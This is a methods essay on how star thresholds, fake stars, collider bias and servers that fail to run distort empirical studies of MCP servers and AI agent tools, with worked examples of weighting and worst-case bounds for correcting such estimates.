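Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked developers why they had starred a particular repository. For each of 4,370 repositories among the 5,000 most-starred on GitHub, they emailed one developer who had recently starred it. Respondents could give several reasons. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% wanted to bookmark the project, and only 36.7% mentioned that they had used it or were using it. Every repository in the survey had at least 1,596 stars, so the reasons may differ for obscure projects, where a few of the stars may come from the developer's friends.

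Stars can also lead developers to use a project. In the same survey, 73% of developers said they consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it. Borges and Valente warn researchers that selecting projects by stars may favour those with active marketing over those with good engineering.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found stars don't correlate highly with downloads or installations. The connection is probably loose for agent tools too, because people can install a server from a registry without opening its GitHub page, and all the servers in a repository share one star count.

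Projects rarely lose stars, so a high count may reflect interest from years ago. Maj and colleagues found that many top-starred projects had been inactive for years. The top of the ranking also changes quickly. In one study they reviewed, nearly 3,000 different projects appeared among the 1,000 most-starred Java projects within two months, so another team can't reconstruct a "top 1,000" without knowing exactly when the researchers collected it.

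### Purchased stars

Some developers buy stars. To detect fake stars, He and colleagues built a program that searches GitHub's public event records for accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within short periods. From July 2019 to December 2024, the program found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 2% of the 326 million stars in the records, and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. In a test on a known malware campaign, it detected 81% of the repositories.

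Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware. The rest mainly promoted AI projects, blockchain projects, applications and tutorials. He et al. also found that fake stars attract real attention for less than two months and become a liability after that. Their data end a month after MCP's release, so they can't show how common fake stars are among MCP servers.

The low star minimums in agent-tool studies are especially easy to meet. A developer with ten willing friends or ten spare accounts can pass a ten-star minimum without buying any stars. He and colleagues would not have counted such a case, because they ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, on the grounds that sellers often require a minimum order of 50. One malware repository they found had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. Without those, it would have failed even a three-star minimum.

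### Findings that change with the sample

Maj and colleagues used random samples to repeat several published studies that had selected projects by stars. One of these studies had reported that Java programmers increasingly write long method chains, in which one command follows another in a single statement. Maj and colleagues also found an increase among top-starred projects, where the share containing chains of length 8 rose by 13 percentage points between 2010 and 2018. In three random samples, the share changed by −2, 0.6 and 0.7 points. With 250 projects for each year, chance could shift such a change by up to about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the top-starred and random samples.

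Another study had compared signs of poor code in machine learning projects with those in popular Python projects. It reported differences for small and large projects but not for medium ones. Most of these differences disappeared in the random samples. But the result for large projects also didn't reappear with a new set of top-starred projects, so selecting projects by stars can't be the only cause.

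A third conclusion held in a random sample. A study of 9,655 popular projects had found that most Python code lacks type annotations, which are optional notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles, and the same was true of the randomly chosen projects. But the popular projects contained close to 800,000 annotations in 2021 and the random sample fewer than 250,000, even though more of the randomly chosen projects had at least one (1,040 against 668). Filtering by stars may therefore preserve a broad conclusion but greatly distort the numbers behind it.

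Filtering can reverse the relationship between two properties. In *The Role of Data Filtering in Open Source Software Ranking and Selection* (2024), Malviya-Thakur and Mockus modelled the number of stars in a random sample of over 100,000 repositories, using each project's commits, duration, authors and core developers. With the other factors held constant, doubling the number of commits was associated with roughly 2% more stars. When they kept only projects with at least ten authors, it was associated with roughly 30% fewer stars.

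Malviya-Thakur and Mockus filtered projects by number of authors rather than by stars, because stars were the outcome they wanted to explain. Their model already included the number of authors, so if it had been correct, filtering by that number would not have systematically changed the other relationships. It did change them, probably because commits and stars are related differently in large and small projects. The negative relationship between commits and stars may be real for large projects, but a researcher who saw only those would wrongly conclude that it holds for projects in general.

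Popular projects can also be more secure, which makes a sample filtered by popularity look safer than the population. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, ran automated security checks on files that set up cloud services. They sorted the projects that used Amazon's cloud into ten groups by stars and calculated the average pass rate for each.

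| Stars | Projects | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 68.9% |
| 3–4 | 81 | 67.2% |
| 5–9 | 75 | 71.8% |
| 10–19 | 52 | 73.3% |
| 20–49 | 48 | 82.9% |
| 50–99 | 24 | 87.0% |
| 100–299 | 23 | 78.0% |
| 300–799 | 11 | 89.3% |
| 800–1,499 | 9 | 98.3% |
| 1,500 or more | 5 | 63.5% |

Verdet and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.933 between stars and pass rate, where 1 would mean that the rate rises with every step up in stars. That figure matches only the nine groups with the fewest stars. The most-starred group had the lowest pass rate, and including it lowers the correlation to about 0.41. Verdet and colleagues note that the projects in this group are broad and that the cloud files play a very small part in them. The group also has only five projects, so its average is unreliable.

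A ten-star minimum would still change the result. Weighting each group by its number of projects gives an average of 80.6% for projects with ten or more stars and 69.3% for the others. The filter would drop 57% of the projects, so the exclusion formula gives a bias of 0.57 × (80.6 − 69.3), or about 6 percentage points. This figure is rough because the study also reports an overall mean that is inconsistent with the group figures. Verdet and colleagues had already excluded projects with fewer than two stars, so those projects' scores are unknown.

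### A false trade-off

Filtering by stars can make two unrelated qualities appear negatively correlated. Imagine 1,000 MCP servers, of which 200 are useful and 200 are carefully engineered. The two qualities are independent, so 40 servers have both. Suppose a server earns ten stars if it has at least one of these qualities and fewer if it has neither.

| Group | Servers | With careful engineering | Share |
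|---|---|---|---|
| All useful servers | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All other servers | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Useful servers with ten stars | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Other servers with ten stars | 160 | 160 | 100% |

In the whole population, useful servers are as likely as others to be carefully engineered. Among the starred servers, the useful ones are less likely to be, and a researcher might conclude that developers of useful tools are less careful. The pattern appears because a server that isn't useful needs careful engineering to get into the sample.

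Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as usefulness and engineering influence stars here. Selecting cases by a collider can create a relationship between its causes. The effect also appears under less strict rules. If 5% of the 640 servers with neither quality also earned ten stars, there would be 192 starred servers that aren't useful, and 83% of them would have careful engineering. Among the useful starred servers, the share would still be 20%.

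Filtering by stars can distort research on risk because the ability to take powerful actions helps make a tool useful. If powerful tools get stars for what they can do, while simpler tools get them mainly for good code, a study of starred servers will find that powerful tools have worse code, even if power and code quality are unrelated among all servers.

### Thresholds in agent-tool studies

Two studies of software faults combined stars with other criteria. Taraghi and colleagues excluded repositories with fewer than ten stars and ten forks, or with no closed issues since November 2024. (An issue is a bug report, request or question on a project's GitHub page.) *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) used the same star and fork thresholds and also required five contributors, 100 commits and at least one open issue. The table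 compares these filters with those of Chidambaram and colleagues and of Hasan and colleagues, who studied the security and maintainability of MCP servers.

| Study | Before the filter | After | Share kept | Rule for keeping a repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 583 | 31% | Ten stars |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 1,774 | 473 | 27% | Ten stars or forks, and several signs of activity |
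| Chidambaram and colleagues | 131,727 | 33,319 | 25% | Three stars, three contributors or 50 commits |
| Taraghi and colleagues | 13,555 | 470 | 3.5% | Ten stars or forks, and a recently closed issue |

Chidambaram and colleagues kept a repository if it met any one of their three thresholds. Requiring all three would have left 3,703 repositories, about a ninth as many. They preferred the looser rule because the stricter one would have removed projects with many stars and commits but a single maintainer. To set the minimum number of commits, they compared the dataset's size at different values and picked a point where the curve bends. This comparison shows how many repositories each value removes, but not whether the removed ones differ in ways that affect the findings.

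Their manual check has a similar gap. It found that 96.8% of 380 kept repositories were genuine projects, but it covered none of the 98,408 that they dropped. All of the dropped repositories contained code and had been active since January 2025, so many could be genuine too. The filter kept 77% of the genuine projects if 10% of the dropped repositories were genuine, but only 40% if half were. Inspecting 380 of the dropped repositories would have been enough to estimate the genuine share to within about 5 percentage points.

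The filter also does not remove mass-produced projects, because an account that publishes automatically can easily reach 50 commits. In the final dataset, 67 accounts had at least ten repositories each, 1,649 in total, and Chidambaram and colleagues suspect these repositories came from templates.

Fixed thresholds also put new projects at a disadvantage. A repository that appeared on 1 May 2026 had only six weeks to reach one of the thresholds before the search on 14 June. In the filtered data, the number of new repositories peaks in March 2026 and then falls by 15% a month. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that part of this fall is probably due to the filter. Researchers could treat old and new repositories more equally by counting only the stars each received in its first 90 days, since GitHub records the date of each star. They would then have to leave out repositories younger than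 90 days and report that exclusion.

Some of the filtering in the two fault studies was unavoidable. Taraghi and colleagues found faults by reading closed issues, so they couldn't study repositories that had none. Their results from the 279 repositories left after manual review can show that a kind of fault exists, but not how common it is among all MCP servers, because servers with few users get few reports, however many faults they have.

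Owotogbe and colleagues treated repositories without open issues as inactive, which also excludes any project whose developers have resolved every report. To test their list of faults, they surveyed 55 developers, who had experienced an average of 20 of its 27 subcategories. But they recruited these developers from the repositories that had passed the filter, so the survey can't show whether less popular servers have other faults.

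Shi and colleagues ranked their search results by stars and screened them until they had 100 servers. Only 7% of these servers' 1,856 tool descriptions included any security guidance, such as a warning against misuse. The share among all servers would be lower if developers of popular servers write better documentation than others, but it could be higher if popular servers have shorter descriptions because users already know them. The study did not include less popular servers for comparison.

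### Ten AutoGen applications

Ranking by stars also affected an early attempt to measure how independently agents act. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) sought to measure this from an agent's code, avoiding the cost and risk of running it. They tried the method on applications that use AutoGen, an open-source agent framework that had more than 2,300 dependents on GitHub at the time.

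Three researchers scored ten applications as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: the actions an agent can take, the environment it runs in, how agents interact with each other, how often they consult a person, and how easily people can see what the agents are doing. Some scores depend on a single setting. For example, AutoGen's `human_input_mode` can make an agent ask for input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

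The study shows the method is workable. The three researchers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 across all attributes, which is substantial agreement. Agreement was much weaker for actions, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, both of which are harder to assess from the code.

In the agreed scores, eight of the ten applications had the highest level of autonomy for actions, meaning their agents can run arbitrary code. Seven had the highest level for human involvement, meaning the agents never consult the user. Five of the applications were AutoGen's most-starred dependents, and Cihon and colleagues chose the other five as "uniquely significant", so the scores don't establish that most AutoGen applications are highly autonomous.

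Popular applications may well be more autonomous than others. Some of the ten, such as AutoGen Studio and Composio, are platforms on which people build their own agents. A platform has to support many tasks, so its developers have good reason to allow arbitrary code, and it can attract stars from people with very different needs. A small program that sorts one company's invoices needs only a few fixed tools and may never get a star. Popular applications could also be less autonomous, since a hobbyist may skip the safeguards that a popular project's users demand.

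Even a random sample of ten would be too small to show what the typical application is like. If eight of ten randomly chosen applications could run arbitrary code, the true share could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. Cihon and colleagues call their study a pilot and list the small sample as a limitation. They propose extending the method to all open-source AutoGen applications, using AI to help with the scoring, and separating applications from platforms. They also remark that developers readily used AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which would need the larger sample to support it because it is a claim about developers in general.

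### When popularity is what matters

Sampling by popularity makes sense when the question is what people are exposed to. A security team that wants to protect as many users as possible should start with the servers that have the most users. In Stein's data, the 13 most popular servers on NPM received 79.3% of the downloads, so examining only those 13 leaves out 20.7% of downloads. Servers that can delete files might account for 60% of downloads among those 13 and 40% among the rest. If so, reporting 60% for all downloads would overstate the share by about 4 percentage points.

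This argument works for downloads, despite their faults, because they roughly measure installations. Nobody knows what share of installations the 100 most-starred servers account for. Stars are better for studying what developers notice when they browse GitHub, since most developers look at the star count before choosing a project. A few hosted servers can have very many users and no stars, so a study of exposure should add them by name.

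### Sampling every level of popularity

A study of all public tools can include popular ones without letting them dominate. Malviya-Thakur and Mockus recommend replacing filtering with stratified sampling, which here means drawing a random sample from each level of popularity. Díaz and colleagues used a simple version of this when they studied the most visible repositories and also sampled less popular ones.

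Suppose that a list contains 100,000 MCP servers and researchers have time to examine 900.

| Stars | Servers | Sample | Sampling rate | Can delete files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | 300 | 0.43% | 20% |
| 1 to 9 | 25,000 | 300 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 10 or more | 5,000 | 300 | 6% | 50% |

Weighting each group by its true size gives an overall share of 24%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A study with a ten-star minimum would report 50%. Even a one-star minimum, like Stein's, would give 33%, because servers without stars make up most of the population. A simple random sample of 900 would also give about 24%, but it would include only about 45 servers from the most popular group.

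Many servers without stars will be toys, but researchers can remove these from the sample by hand instead of using stars to guess which servers are toys. They should decide beforehand what counts as a toy, based on the contents of the repository, such as whether it has at least one finished tool. If 120 of 300 servers sampled from the 70,000 without stars turn out to be toys, then about 42,000 of the 70,000 are real. By inspecting 300 repositories, researchers can therefore estimate roughly how many real servers a star filter would have discarded.

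Equal samples aren't always best. If researchers mainly want the overall share, they should examine more servers from the largest group, because it contributes most of the uncertainty. Rare properties also need larger samples. If 0.5% of the servers without stars can make payments, a sample of 300 would probably include only one or two that can, although the whole group would contain 350. Researchers should publish the size and sampling rate of each group, because others need both to combine the groups correctly.

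## Handling repositories that fail to run

After drawing a sample of servers, researchers can read the code, run it, or both. Running a server can show which tools it creates at startup and whether they work, which the code and documentation may not reveal. But many servers never start on a researcher's computer, and researchers who measure only those that do narrow their sample further, often without planning to.

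### What counts as running

To be useful, a server must install, start, return a list of its tools, and carry out tool calls as described. *HerAgent* (Ye, 2026) criticizes studies of automatic set-up for counting a project as working once its dependencies install or some of its tests run, because neither shows that the program itself can run.

For MCPZoo, Wu and colleagues reached the third stage. They built each server into a container, which packages a program with everything it needs, and counted the server as runnable only if it started and answered basic requests, including one for its tool list.

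A server that passes this check can still have broken tools. *From REST to MCP* (2025) studied tools generated automatically from descriptions of online services. Of the 2,190 tools, 416 (19%) failed in use because login information in those descriptions was missing or incorrect. Owotogbe and colleagues collected 833 reports of faults that, like these, appear only after a server starts. They excluded problems with building or deploying servers, so their list can't show how often servers fail to start.

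The stage a repository has to reach depends on the research question. Researchers can count the servers that offer payment tools from their tool lists, but they have to call a payment tool to learn whether it rejects a negative amount.

### Why servers fail

A server can fail for at least five reasons. They differ in whether the server still works for the people who normally use it.

| Cause | Example | Does it work for its usual users? | What researchers can do |
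|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency | The server needs a package version that no longer exists | Often, on computers that already have the package | Find or replace the package |
| Unsupported language or system | A Windows program on a Mac | Yes | Use another computer |
| Absent credentials | An email server without a mailbox password | Yes | Open a test account |
| Outside service | A subscription that the researchers lack, or a company that has closed | Yes if the service still exists | Pay for the service or simulate it |
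| Faulty code | A crash at every start | No | Repair the code or exclude the server |

Readers need separate counts of servers that crash for everybody and servers that lack only a password, because only the second kind belongs to the population of tools that people can use. The items that Stein's funnel removed need separate counts too.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, had most of these problems when they tested the tools of 1,360 MCP servers. About 30% of the servers required access tokens (passwords for programs) that the researchers couldn't get, for example because the service demanded a credit card or a company login. Other servers needed a database, a desktop application or Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Several didn't run reliably even when set up correctly.

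### Tools that need accounts

Whether a repository runs probably depends on what its tool does. A tool that sends email needs a mailbox, one that makes payments needs an account with a bank or payment company, and one that looks up customers needs a company's records. A tool that searches a local folder or tidies up code needs only the computer it runs on. A sample of repositories that run without extra setup should therefore contain too many local and developer tools, and too few tools that handle money or personal data.

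Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used internet scans to find 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anybody use their tools without logging in. In a random sample of these open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, though at least one was a serious exception, a customer database with over 5,000 records that its owner had meant to keep internal. A study that called only the tools it could reach without credentials would therefore describe mainly test servers.

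Servers that require a login were much harder to test. Zhou and colleagues began with 2,428 that use OAuth, a standard that lets an application use somebody's account without learning the password. They kept the 1,118 that appeared to let new applications register automatically, then removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to need no login. They could test only 119 of the remaining 699 (17%). Strict company access controls blocked 316 others.

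All 119 tested servers had at least one security flaw. This may not be true of the 316 untested servers, because companies that control access strictly may also build their logins more carefully. Zhou and colleagues rightly limit their percentages to the 119.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that accounts are a smaller obstacle than this. They had tool descriptions from all 1,360 servers, apparently including those they couldn't get tokens for. Missing credentials may therefore block tool calls more often than tool listing.

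Researchers can also test many tools that need accounts by signing up for them. Zhao and colleagues looked for three abilities that matter for data leaks: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. By running the tools, they confirmed that 20 of 54 communication and email servers (37%) could send data out, the highest share of any category, as could 11 of 85 finance and blockchain servers. Their later tests included tools for Gmail and Slack, which offer free accounts. Tools that need a credit card or a company's approval are the most likely to be missing from such a study.

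The missing tokens also affect the overall result. Zhao and colleagues confirmed at least one of the three abilities in 370 of the 1,360 servers (27.2%), but that total includes about 400 servers whose tokens they couldn't get. If none of the 370 is among those, about 39% of the testable servers have at least one of the abilities.

Start rates for each type of tool would be better evidence, but they are hard to obtain. Researchers often classify a server by its tool list, which they can get only if the server starts. Servers that fail to start therefore have no label, so researchers can't check whether payment servers, for example, fail more often than others.

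### The servers that Huang and colleagues could start

This difficulty affects *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), a large study that looked for MCP servers with tools that can reach files beyond their stated purpose. Its filtering steps show how few servers a study of running software may end up describing.

| Step | Servers | Share of listings |
|---|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 | 100% |
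| Open-source listings | 17,919 | 84.9% |
| Local open-source servers that they tried to start | 7,222 | 34.2% |
| Servers in the final triage | 4,806 | 22.8% |

Most of the exclusions came before Huang and colleagues tried to run any servers. They left out remote servers, forks, archived repositories and servers whose code was unavailable. The forks may have been just copies, but many of the remote servers were probably in use.

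Whether a local server started depended strongly on its programming language. The share that started was 86.3% for Python, 72.7% for Node (the usual system for running JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser), 34.2% for C#, 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust. If researchers try 100 Python servers and 100 Rust servers, about 86 and 12 will start at these rates, so Python's share of the sample rises from 50% to 88%.

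In the actual study, Node and Python made up 97% of the servers triaged. If nearly every server that started was also triaged, the start rates imply that other languages made up about 11% to 25% of the servers tried, compared with 3% of those triaged. Part of the difference in start rates may come from the researchers' set-up, because developers often distribute Rust and Go programs ready-built, and building them from source takes extra software. The low rates therefore don't necessarily mean that Rust or Go servers are badly made.

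One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started, which leaves little data from the other eight for comparing registries.

In the triage, a language model sorted the 4,806 servers into twelve functional categories and recorded whether each could work with files. It found file abilities in 2,131 servers, of which 787 weren't in the file-system category. These 787 are the 16.4% of all servers that Huang and colleagues report in their abstract. They describe this mismatch as a coarse screening signal because many servers have good reasons to save files, such as storing an agent's memory. They also had no independent labels for measuring the signal's accuracy.

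The 16.4% figure is the share of triaged servers that deserve a closer look, not an estimate of how many MCP servers have a flaw. Readers could also mistake it for a share of the 21,097 listings, because the sentence in the abstract begins with them. Huang and colleagues tried 7,222 servers but didn't triage 2,416 of them. The file abilities of those 2,416 are unknown, so the share among all 7,222 could be much higher or lower.

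Huang and colleagues ran selected tools and confirmed a flaw in 150 cases. Each case pairs a tool with a test policy, and one server can have several cases. Dividing 150 by the 4,806 servers would therefore not give the share of servers with a flaw.

Huang and colleagues openly report the selection bias, including the start rates and the dominance of PulseMCP. They accurately write that their estimates "describe this locally runnable open-source corpus". They are less careful when they connect their finding that 54.3% of the suspicious code was in Node files to a missing safety feature in the TypeScript SDK, because Node would account for a large share of the findings in any sample with so many Node servers. The types of mistake are better evidence, since Python files contain more of the cases with no safety check and Node files contain more of those with a faulty check.

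### Restricting the sample before the test

Some studies avoid failures by choosing tools that are easier to run. Zhao and colleagues included only servers that launch with a single command, either `npx` for NPM packages or `uvx` for Python packages. These commands fetch a server and its dependencies, which removes most of the installation work. According to Padilla, local servers are mainly distributed as NPM and Python packages, so the restriction keeps the most common kind but drops remote servers and local ones that people have to build from source. The included servers may also be better finished than the excluded ones, because publishing a package takes extra work.

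A study with a high start rate isn't necessarily less biased. Suppose there are 1,000 servers, 300 of which are packages, and that 285 of the packages and 315 of the other servers start. A study that tries all 1,000 has a start rate of 60% and can measure 600 servers, while a study limited to packages has a start rate of 95% but can measure only 285.

For MCP-Eco, Tounoussi and colleagues automatically contacted servers and asked each for a list of its tools. They could test only servers that needed no credentials or local set-up and for which they had a launch command or web address. They had 45,272 commands and addresses for 78,302 candidates, so they never tested at least 42% of the candidates. They warn that a missing record doesn't show that a server has no tools, because the attempt may have failed or never taken place.

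MCP-Eco also contains tool lists copied from the directory Glama, labeled separately from the tools that servers reported directly. Researchers who add the two together will count some tools twice. But because the lists are labeled, researchers could compare the Glama lists of servers that responded with the Glama lists of those that didn't. If payment tools are more common among the servers that didn't respond, a study that contacts servers without credentials will underestimate how common those tools are.

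### What automatic repair can recover

Getting other people's software to run was already a problem before MCP. According to *RAT* (2026), manual set-up held back early benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a 2023 test of whether AI can fix real software. Researchers now use AI agents for much of the set-up. An agent reads a project's files, installs what seems necessary, and uses any error messages to adjust its next attempt.

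MCPZoo shows how much set-up effort can matter. For the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues used a program that rewrote a server's container instructions after each failed build, up to a fixed number of attempts, and got 16,356 servers running. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 version in which several agents diagnose and repair problems, including some that appear only when a server runs. That version has more than 37,288 runnable servers.

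The number of distinct servers in MCPZoo grew by only 15% between the two versions, from 56,053 to 64,611, while the number of runnable ones grew by 128%, to 37,288. Better set-up therefore probably explains most of the increase in runnable servers, and many that looked broken in December may have needed only a different configuration. Even so, the runnable servers are at most 58% of the distinct ones, or 33% of all 113,927 entries if the count includes duplicates.

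Success rates for agents that set up repositories are hard to compare because the tests differ. *EnvPilot* (2026) uses 112 tasks in nine languages and requires the agent to run at least one of the project's own test suites. *EnvAgent* (2026) applies 2,108 separate checks to 54 repositories, since a program can launch without the configuration or functions it needs. Ye's system outperformed earlier methods by 66.7% on complex projects in C and C++. In each comparison, it also set up between 11 and 30 projects that no earlier method could. But *RAT* cautions that existing benchmarks don't reflect the distribution of real repositories, so their success rates can't predict how many failed MCP servers an agent would recover.

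A test with MCP servers has the same limitation. In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) gave an agent 60 real faults to repair. It fixed 34 (57%) at the first attempt and 41 (68%) within three, compared with 18 and 26 for a simpler agent using the same model. The faults it failed to fix often involved configuration or packaging, problems that also commonly prevent a server from starting.

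These rates are probably too optimistic for an ordinary sample. The faults came from Python repositories with at least 10 stars and 10 forks, and the developers had already found a fix for every one. Taraghi and colleagues chose the tasks with variety and reproducibility in mind, so faults that depend on outside services were less likely to qualify. The agent also got feedback from a test written for each fault, which researchers trying to repair failed servers usually don't have.

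An agent repairing a repository can install a missing package, but it can't lawfully invent a company account or bring back a service that has closed. If agents repair only the technical failures, most of the servers that still don't run will be those that need accounts. The repairs would then increase the sample size without adding the missing payment and customer-record tools.

Repairs can also change what researchers measure. Installing a database leaves the server's code as its developer wrote it, but if an agent rewrites the code, for example by removing a feature that causes a crash, the repaired server may have fewer abilities than the original. Researchers should record code changes separately and check that the property they are studying hasn't changed.

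### Reading code instead of running it

Static analysis avoids many of these losses because researchers can read code that won't start, but they may still exclude servers when they can't verify how to start them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with 17,972 candidate servers and removed 3,699 with bad links or no verifiable startup interface, 3,450 without tools, and 702 duplicates. It then searched the code of the remaining 10,121 servers, which had 90,200 tools, for security flaws.

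A language model flagged possible flaws, and automatic checks discarded many of them, leaving 27,123 reports. To test the reports' accuracy, Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, stratified by language and source, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them in an isolated environment. They confirmed 124 (82.7%).

The other 26 reports weren't necessarily wrong. Zha and colleagues counted some as unconfirmed because they didn't have the login or storage service that the server needed, so the true precision could be higher than 82.7%. The sample also provides little evidence about the largest servers., Servers with 50 or more tools supplied 31% of all reports about combinations of tools, but none of the 20 reports of that kind in the sample.

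When Zha and colleagues switched off some of the automatic checks, reports for the same 100 servers rose from 150 to 519, and confirmed reports rose from 124 to 168. Their full method had therefore missed at least 44 real flaws, about a quarter of the 168. It may also miss code that a program generates as it runs and anything that happens inside an outside service.

Other scanners are much less precise. Semgrep, which searches code for known patterns, produced 141 reports on the same 100 servers, and Zha and colleagues confirmed only 27 (19%). Chen and colleagues found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts they checked by hand were correct. A study that counts unchecked reports can therefore greatly overestimate how common flaws are.

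Dynamic testing tends to miss abilities that tools have. Zhao and colleagues judged from tool descriptions that 5,666 tools had at least one of three abilities, but they confirmed only 1,062 by running them. Some of the other 4,604 probably lacked the abilities, while others may not have been tested fairly because an account or database was missing. Huang and colleagues note that their tests can also miss an effect that never appears in the server's response or occurs only under conditions they didn't reproduce.

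Static analysis and execution are most useful together. Researchers can analyse the code of every server, then run a random sample and check how often the results agree. If static analysis is accurate for the servers that run, its results for those that don't are more credible, though servers that need accounts may rely more on outside services that the code doesn't show.

### Recording and reducing failures

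Researchers should record the last stage that each server reached, the error message and the cause of the failure, or mark the cause as unknown. Zhou and colleagues make a good start by dividing their 573 untestable servers into 316 behind company controls, 50 that didn't support automatic registration after all, and 207 with connection or execution failures. The last group could include both temporary outages and programs that never work, and a second attempt a week later would help to separate them. Researchers should also record the commit identifier, because results drift over time when a test isn't tied to one version of the code, as *EnvPilot* notes.

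Researchers can then use the log to see which accounts would be most useful. If 40 servers need the same email service, one test account may be enough for all of them. Some payment companies offer test accounts in which no real money moves. Where researchers can't get an account, they can write a program that imitates the service with invented data. This simulation may be enough for a server to start and its tools to respond, but it can't show how the tools would handle behaviour that the researchers didn't foresee.

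Some servers will still fail to run, usually too many to repair. Researchers should pick a random subset of them and try hard to repair every one, including the unpromising ones. A random subset can represent all the failures in a corrected estimate, but repairing only the servers that look easiest tells researchers only about easy failures.

Researchers should report each type of failure in its own row of the published results. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of 1,000 local servers can make payments. Researchers run the servers they can, supplying accounts and extra software where necessary, and read the code of the rest.

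| Outcome | Servers | With a payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starts unaided | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Starts with a test account | 250 | 75 (30%) |
| Starts with extra software | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Crashes for everybody | 100 | 5 (5%) |

A study of only the servers that start unaided would find that 5% can make payments. Of the 900 servers that people can use, 110 (12%) can, so the exclusion bias is about −7 percentage points. Almost all of this bias comes from excluding servers that need an account. Repairing only the 100 servers that crash would have enlarged the sample but left the estimate at 5%.

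## Correcting an estimate and stating its limits

Most studies leave some servers unmeasured. Researchers can still work out how much those servers could change the result, and can often correct for them.

An invented example makes the methods easy to compare because the right answer is known. A registry lists 10,000 servers, and researchers want to know what share can act irreversibly, for example by sending money or deleting records. They find out by running each server, and they know beforehand from the documentation which servers need credentials.

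| Servers | Number | Can act irreversibly | Start | Start and can act irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need no credentials | 6,000 | 1,200 (20%) | 4,800 (80%) | 960 |
| Need credentials | 4,000 | 2,400 (60%) | 400 (10%) | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,600 (36%) | 5,200 (52%) | 1,200 |

The researchers can't see the third column. If they report only what they observed, they will estimate that 23.1% of servers (1,200 of 5,200) can act irreversibly, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. The true rate is 36%, about 13 points higher, because half of the 4,800 servers that failed to start can act irreversibly.

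### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing data without guessing what they contain. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he starts with what the data show under no assumptions about the missing cases, then asks how much each added assumption narrows the answer.

With no assumptions, the 4,800 failed servers could all lack the property or all have it. If none can act irreversibly, the total is the 1,200 that researchers observed, or 12% of the 10,000. If all of them can, the total is 6,000, or 60%. In general, if researchers measure a share *r* of the servers and find the property at rate *k*,

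lowest possible rate = *rk*

highest possible rate = *rk* + (1 − *r*)

The bounds, 12% and 60%, are 48 percentage points apart because 48% of the servers are missing. Collecting more servers doesn't narrow the range if the same share of them fails. Horowitz and Manski (1995) note that when answers are missing, researchers usually can't make an exact estimate without assumptions they can't test, but they can still calculate bounds. Even this wide range is enough to reject a claim that fewer than a tenth of the servers can act irreversibly.

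The same calculation applies to the data from Huang and colleagues, who flagged 787 of 4,806 servers for having file abilities outside the file-system category. They had tried to start 7,222 local servers, so 2,416 have no label. The flagged share of all 7,222 is therefore between 10.9% (787 / 7,222) and 44.4% (3,203 / 7,222). The published 16.4% applies to all 7,222 only if the unlabelled servers have the same rate as the labelled ones.

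These bounds also assume that the 4,806 labels are correct. If up to 10% of them were wrong, the range would widen to 4–51%.

Bounds can be so wide that they give almost no information. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply them to a poll before the 2024 US presidential election. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without assumptions about the 98.6% who did not take part, the estimate that minimizes the largest possible error is the midpoint of the bounds, which is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

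The midpoint in the server example is 36%, which equals the true rate only by coincidence. If 20% of the failed servers could act irreversibly, the true rate would be 21.6% and the midpoint would still be 36%.

Partial knowledge about the failed servers narrows the range. Suppose the researchers read those servers' documentation and conclude that between 30% and 70% of them can act irreversibly. The overall rate is then between 12% + 0.48 × 30% and 12% + 0.48 × 70%, or 26.4% to 45.6%. If they assume only that the failed servers are at least as likely as the others to have this ability, because credentials often protect money and records, the range is 23.1% to 60%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

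Dividing the servers into groups shows where the uncertainty comes from, though it doesn't narrow the bounds by itself. The range is 16% to 36% for servers that need no credentials and 6% to 96% for those that do, and these combine to the same 12% to 60%. Servers that need credentials account for 36 of the 48 percentage points between the combined bounds, so a few more test accounts would help more than better build software.

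### Weighting the servers that start

To get a single number instead of a range, researchers can weight the servers they measured. They know that 60% of the listed servers need no credentials and 40% do, so they combine the observed rates in those proportions:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%

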